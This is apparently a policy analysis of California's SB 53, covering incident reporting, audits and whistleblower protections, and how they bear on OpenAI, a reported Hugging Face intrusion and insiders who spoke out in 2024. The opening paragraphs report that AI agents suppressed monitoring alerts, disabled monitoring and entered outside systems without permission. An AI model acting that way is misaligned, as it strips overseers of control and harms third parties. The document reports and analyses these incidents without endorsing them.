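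A later discovery fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents were not in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI might still argue that the agents did not deceive anyone, or that what they did had not materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If OpenAI reported the episode to Cal OES, the report is confidential.

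Legislators created part of this gap deliberately. The Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis lists an amendment, made to address opponents' concerns, that limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. Legislators could reverse that change by requiring developers to report any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission. Such a duty would have added little to what OpenAI disclosed within days about the attack on Hugging Face. It could have mattered much more for the German website. If OpenAI had recognised that incident in May, the state would have heard of it weeks before July.

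If Cal OES keeps to its reading, its first annual report may describe few or no incidents, even though OpenAI allegedly acknowledged more than 80 losses of control in the year the report covers. The Attorney General's lawsuit does not depend on the duty to report incidents. It alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law.

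### Audits, inspections and wider duties

California has begun to consider alternatives that rely less on companies' honesty. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also widen incident reporting and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

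Together, such measures could in principle satisfy all four conditions without a whistleblower. Outside testers can discover dangers that the company has missed. A wider duty can cover incidents that cause no injury. An auditor can read the company's logs without redactions and check whether its account is true. Inspectors also don't have to wait for an employee to risk her career. Ganz and Koch object to SB 53 partly because it leaves employees to report concrete dangers. They hoped that Cal OES would use the law to demand detailed assessments from companies, but the enacted text gives the office no express power to decide what those assessments contain. Demanding that detail would probably require new legislation.

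The terms of access limited what the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack could establish. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were or how effectively it had responded. Calvin praised their work, but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

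These limits are a stronger argument for compulsory audits than against audits, since a company could not bargain over access that the law guaranteed. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company throughout the year, could also have followed up the activity in May as it happened, instead of reconstructing it in August.

Even so, an auditor has to choose which of thousands of tests to examine, and will usually rely on staff to explain the records. An employee can tell the auditor that the company reported a reassuring result for a test it never ran, or that a team moved its discussion to private messages. The best evidence that this help remains valuable comes from research on corporate fraud. In the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, employees detected more frauds than auditors did. AI auditors have less experience than accountants and fewer agreed standards, so they may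 miss more at first.

Outside evaluators may also find it hard to report concerns. Ganz and Koch point out that SB 53 does not protect them, and that non-disclosure agreements can bar them from taking a concern to the company's board or a regulator. An audit law could solve this by requiring auditors to report serious dangers to the state. Until one does, an evaluator whose client ignores her warning may have less freedom to repeat it than an employee covered by SB 53.

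Legislators can adopt wider incident-reporting duties quickly, and companies can comply at modest cost. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the organisations able to assess models. The government needs both, because Cal OES cannot tell from a list of reported incidents which ones a company left out. New York and Illinois, like California, have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

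Investigative powers have the best record so far. The more than 80 incidents became known after the Attorney General's office questioned OpenAI. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, and that attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI. But California opened its investigation only after the attack had become public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the state might have had no reason to question OpenAI.

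The alternatives could probably replace whistleblowers as a source of facts that a company routinely records and an official would think to request, such as testing dates, computing budgets and standard contracts. They are also better at finding dangers that nobody in the company has noticed. Employees would remain most useful where records are false or incomplete, or for establishing what managers knew.

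By 16 November, California had served a subpoena and filed a lawsuit, but Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The same day, the office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

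## Whether the enacted protections would have covered the people who spoke

In September 2025, the Legislature tightened the conditions for protection under SB 53, excluding many people who might notice a danger. An OpenAI employee who answered the Attorney General's call for information in November 2026 would have to meet those conditions to be protected. Neither the enacted law nor the broader July 2025 version would have protected most of the insiders who criticised OpenAI in 2024, because they had already left the company, spoke to the public, or both.

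### How the provisions narrowed in 2025

The San Francisco Public Press found in December 2025 that the whistleblower protections in early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. But AIWI objected at the time that the draft protected only reports of risks to at least 100 people or of at least $1 billion in damage.

By July the bill also covered outside evaluators. It barred a developer from using a contract or policy to stop an organisation that assessed catastrophic risk, or its staff, from informing the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. As the Assembly privacy committee summarised it, the clause did not forbid retaliation, so a developer could still have refused to hire the evaluator again.

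Most of the cuts came between 2 and 5 September, days before the committee's final hearing. The table compares the 8 July version of the bill with the enacted law.

| | Bill of 8 July | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a catastrophic risk | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside evaluators | Contracts could not stop them from informing the authorities | No provision |
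| What the report must show | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Number of people at risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |

The lower casualty threshold, which Senator Wiener accepted in July, made more dangers reportable, but the "single incident" rule narrowed what employees could report. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times. An employee might be unable to report that risk under the enacted law, whereas the July wording could have covered it as a course of conduct.

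Legislators could easily have missed the new limit on which employees were covered. The Assembly privacy committee's September analysis opens with a list of significant changes that includes the removal of contractors but not this limit. The same summary still describes protections for "employees of frontier model developers", although a later page gives the narrower definition. The Assembly Judiciary Committee did examine the whistleblower provisions, but it had approved the bill by mid-July, when the provisions still covered employees in general.

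### Who asked for the changes, and the case for them

It is fairly clear that contractors were removed because CalChamber and its allies had objected to counting them as employees. Committee staff wrote that the September amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". It is much less clear who proposed the limit on employees.

The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the limit. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and advocacy groups but withheld direct communications with Wiener's office, under an exemption that allowed but did not require it to do so. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had held discussions with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", but neither fact shows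 that TechNet or Anthropic asked for the limit.

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the newspaper the fullest explanation. He said AI companies had asked Wiener's team to consider the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people qualified for protection, many more might use it unfairly. Encode wanted to protect the public without exposing companies' trade secrets or letting whistleblowers attack them "in public or in private".

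Trade secrets are a weak reason for limiting which employees may report, because SB 53 does not protect anyone who publishes those secrets. If more employees were eligible, more secrets could reach the Attorney General, but the law requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing a report with other agencies.

Gandhi's worry about unfair use is more persuasive. An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could report a danger and then claim that the company had fired her for reporting it. The company's heavy burden of proof could make even a weak claim expensive to defend against. Covering fewer employees limits the number of such disputes. LawAI adds that people who manage these risks are well placed to judge them, so their reports may be better informed.

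However, the source of an anonymous report is easier to find in a small group. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify people who use the internal channel, especially if only covered employees have access to it. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

Some early supporters were disappointed by the law's narrower scope. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network told the San Francisco Public Press that it threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protections to certain jobs and certain threats. Ganz and Koch were most concerned about outside evaluators, who are free of some of the commercial pressures on a developer's own staff.

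Some contractors may still qualify, because removing contractors as a category did not change who counts as an employee under California law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, advises AI developers to make sure their contractors and service providers also comply, because the state defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one developer on a long contract might have a case. Someone employed by an independent evaluator such as METR would have a much weaker one.

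### Four cases from 2024

The table shows whether each person or group who spoke would have met SB 53's conditions for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the disclosure duties if the law had been in force since 2022 and had covered OpenAI and its models.

| Person or group | Employee when they spoke? | Covered role? | Reportable subject? | Protected recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in the letter and interviews | No | Unclear | Doubtful | No |
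| William Saunders, in Senate testimony | No | Probably | Possibly | Unclear |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a memo shared with directors | Yes | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter anonymously | Yes | Unknown | No | No |
| Two former OpenAI employees who signed it anonymously | No | Unknown | No | No |

The first column matters because the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for" certain risks and does not mention former employees. A person who is fired for making a report at work can surely sue afterwards, because otherwise the ban on retaliation would be useless. A person who resigns first and reports later has a weaker claim. She could point out that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes. The company could reply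 that she was no longer responsible for anything when she reported.

To be protected, Kokotajlo would have needed to report the GPT-4 test in India before he left, and to an authority or a superior instead of a newspaper. A chatbot that insulted users posed no specific and substantial danger to more than 50 people. But if OpenAI's framework had promised that the joint safety board would review every model, the missing review might have been a breach of the law. An employee in any job could then have reported it under Section 1102.5. OpenAI could have answered that Microsoft had skipped the review, and that Kokotajlo had only heard about it from colleagues. A court would have had to decide whether the colleagues' account gave him reasonable cause to believe the law had been broken.

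Saunders had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied loss of control. The law covers employees responsible for addressing certain incidents, including loss of control, but OpenAI might have argued that research on future systems did not make him responsible for addressing incidents involving existing ones. The weak security he spoke about could qualify because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model. But theft of the weights would not be enough by itself, and GPT-4 was probably not capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe.

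Saunders told a Senate subcommittee about these weaknesses, and it is unclear whether Congress is a "federal authority". Section 1102.5 separately protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe their testimony reveals a violation of law. Saunders had also already resigned, which would again have been a problem.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to meeting every condition. He worked on long-term safety and was still employed when he shared his memo about foreign theft with board members, who probably count as people with authority over him. If a court accepted that the memo described a qualifying danger, or a breach of security promises in OpenAI's framework, he could have sued over the formal warning he says he received for sharing it.

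Aschenbrenner would have found it harder to challenge his dismissal than the warning. OpenAI could have tried to prove that it would have fired him anyway for sending a planning document to outside researchers, who are not protected recipients. He could therefore have lost a claim over the dismissal even if he had won one over the warning.

The anonymous signatories complained publicly about secrecy and weak protections in general, but did not report a specific danger. If one of the four current employees among them had privately sent the Attorney General evidence of a danger that involved no violation of law, protection would have depended on that employee's job, which outsiders do not know.

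The September amendments would have made little difference to whether these statements were protected. The July bill also did not protect disclosures to the press or the public, and AIWI had unsuccessfully sought protection for employees who go public when the authorities mishandle a report or the danger is urgent. Its summary did not mention former employees. The amendments matter more for people other than those who became well known in 2024, such as an engineer outside the safety team or an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

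### Reports made before anyone is harmed

The San Francisco Public Press correctly concluded that many high-profile insiders would have lacked protection, but it attributed this to their job titles and to their raising problems before any harm occurred. Its comparison of whistleblower laws lists reports made before harm as "not protected" under SB 53. LawAI, however, reads the law as protecting covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk before it causes harm.

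The text supports LawAI's reading. A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Neither phrase requires an injury. The newspaper seems to have relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, and most forms of such an incident require harm. But in the Labor Code chapter, that term only helps define who is a covered employee and does not limit what the employee may report.

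The law requires reasonable cause, though the newspaper also wrote that an employee must accurately predict a catastrophe, and Rosenberg said she would need "a crystal ball". Suppose a covered employee sees repeated tests in which a model gives a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen, and learns that her company plans to release the model without safeguards. She could report the danger before the release, even if the tests later turned out to be flawed.

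When the newspaper asked Wiener whether employees were protected before harm occurred, he said he thought the protection applied "before or after". He was right about catastrophic risks, and the protection also covers breaches of the disclosure duties before or after harm occurs.

The critics have a stronger case about the size of the danger. An employee who expected a model to kill 20 people could not report that as a catastrophic risk, either before or after the deaths, and would instead need evidence that someone had broken a law. LawAI makes the related criticism that SB 53 does not protect warnings about the risk of a critical safety incident as such. Since few people can predict whether a new kind of failure would hurt 40 people or 60, some employees may stay silent even when the law would have protected them.

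Employees who work on government projects face further limits. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Sophie Luskin objected in Tech Policy Press that lawful activity can still be deadly, as nuclear testing in Nevada was. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in a military contract might therefore override an employee's right to report, though a court would first have to find that she could not obey both the clause and the act.

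### Whether SB 53 forbids equity clawbacks

OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity is the best-documented way an AI company has discouraged criticism. SB 53's whistleblower chapter forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, and it does not list the forms retaliation can take. Cancelling an employee's shares because she wrote to the Attorney General would be retaliation in the ordinary sense of the word. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects salary and benefits but "says nothing" about such clawbacks, but the chapter does not mention salary or benefits either.

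The newspaper also misread the law's statement that "loss of value of equity" does not count as damage to property or loss of property, taking it to prevent whistleblowers from recovering a fall in the value of their shares. Those terms appear in the chapter only in the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the sentence means that a billion-dollar fall in the value of a company's shares is not a catastrophe. The same sentence appears in the disclosure part of the act, which does not deal with compensating employees, and the Assembly privacy committee listed it among the exemptions from catastrophic risk.

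A contract under which employees could lose equity for reporting is a slightly harder case, because SB 53 bans contracts that "prevent" a protected report. A company could argue that its contract only made reporting expensive. That argument should fail if courts interpret the act liberally, since a threat to take $2 million would stop most people as effectively as a ban. An employee could also ask a judge to stop the company from canceling her equity or excluding her from a share sale while her case continued.

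These protections would leave much of OpenAI's 2024 agreement intact. If the researcher with $2 million in vested units told the Attorney General about a qualifying danger while she worked at OpenAI, the company could not lawfully take her units in response. But SB 53 would not stop the company from taking them if she posted the same facts on social media. It also does not protect the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, which Kokotajlo refused to sign away.

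OpenAI gave people up to 60 days after they left to sign their exit agreements. Someone who signed after leaving might no longer have been a covered employee, so the company could argue that the ban on restrictive contracts did not apply. The conditions in the holding company's documents would be easier to challenge because they also threatened people who still worked there.

It is unclear what an employee could recover in court. Luskin points out in Tech Policy Press that SB 53 does not specify back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages, but Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer. SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, and Luskin notes that California courts already allow claims for dismissals that violate public policy. The act permits arbitration agreements, so a company might be able to keep the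 dispute out of open court.

### Whistleblower laws elsewhere

Wiener said SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about a safety practice that broke no law. The San Francisco Public Press found older examples in aviation, car manufacturing and railways, and in California's health care law. Many of those laws also protect contractors. SB 53 is new in applying this protection specifically to frontier AI, but its threshold of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage is unusually high.

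New York's labor law already protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, such a danger can include significant harm to a single person, and the law also covers contractors. An employee in New York with Aschenbrenner's concerns would not have needed to show that a theft could hurt more than 50 people.

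New York's legislature had included separate whistleblower protections in its AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version in December 2025, and the San Francisco Public Press reported that the state would rely on its existing labor law instead. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), but AI employees in New York can already use the labor law.

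The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley proposed in May 2025, would fit the events of 2024 better than either state's law. In Tech Policy Press, Luskin explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations in good faith. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it would void arbitration agreements. These terms would remove the main doubts about whether Saunders and the subject he spoke about would be covered. When Luskin wrote in October 2025, the act was still a bill, so employees could not rely on it.

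The European Union's Whistleblower Directive goes further on public disclosure. AIWI cites it as a precedent for protecting people who go public when the authorities fail to handle a report properly or the danger is urgent. LawAI notes that the directive also protects relatives, which would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel in late 2025, and Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might use it if they found no expert office in the United States. A Californian who did so would take a risk, because SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among its protected recipients.

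### Use of the protections so far

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in 2026, while SB 53 was in force, and their dismissals show how a claim might proceed. All three worked on safety or alignment, so they could plausibly argue they were covered employees. Balesni's talks with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak's internal objection about METR's access, may have reached protected recipients, but the researchers' conversations with Ryan Greenblatt did not.

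The main obstacle to coverage would be the subject of their warnings. A general worry that future models will be harder to monitor is probably not specific enough, whereas a claim that a particular model was likely to escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe would be stronger. If any of the researchers could show that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce clear and convincing evidence of the policy breaches it has so far described only in general terms.

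The Attorney General's first annual summary of employees' reports, due from 1 January 2027, will cover only reports under the new Labor Code chapter that the office has reviewed. The law does not require the summary to include concerns that employees raise inside their companies or with federal authorities, or reports from other staff under Section 1102.5. A low figure could therefore mean that few covered employees went to the state, even if many used the internal channels SB 53 created.
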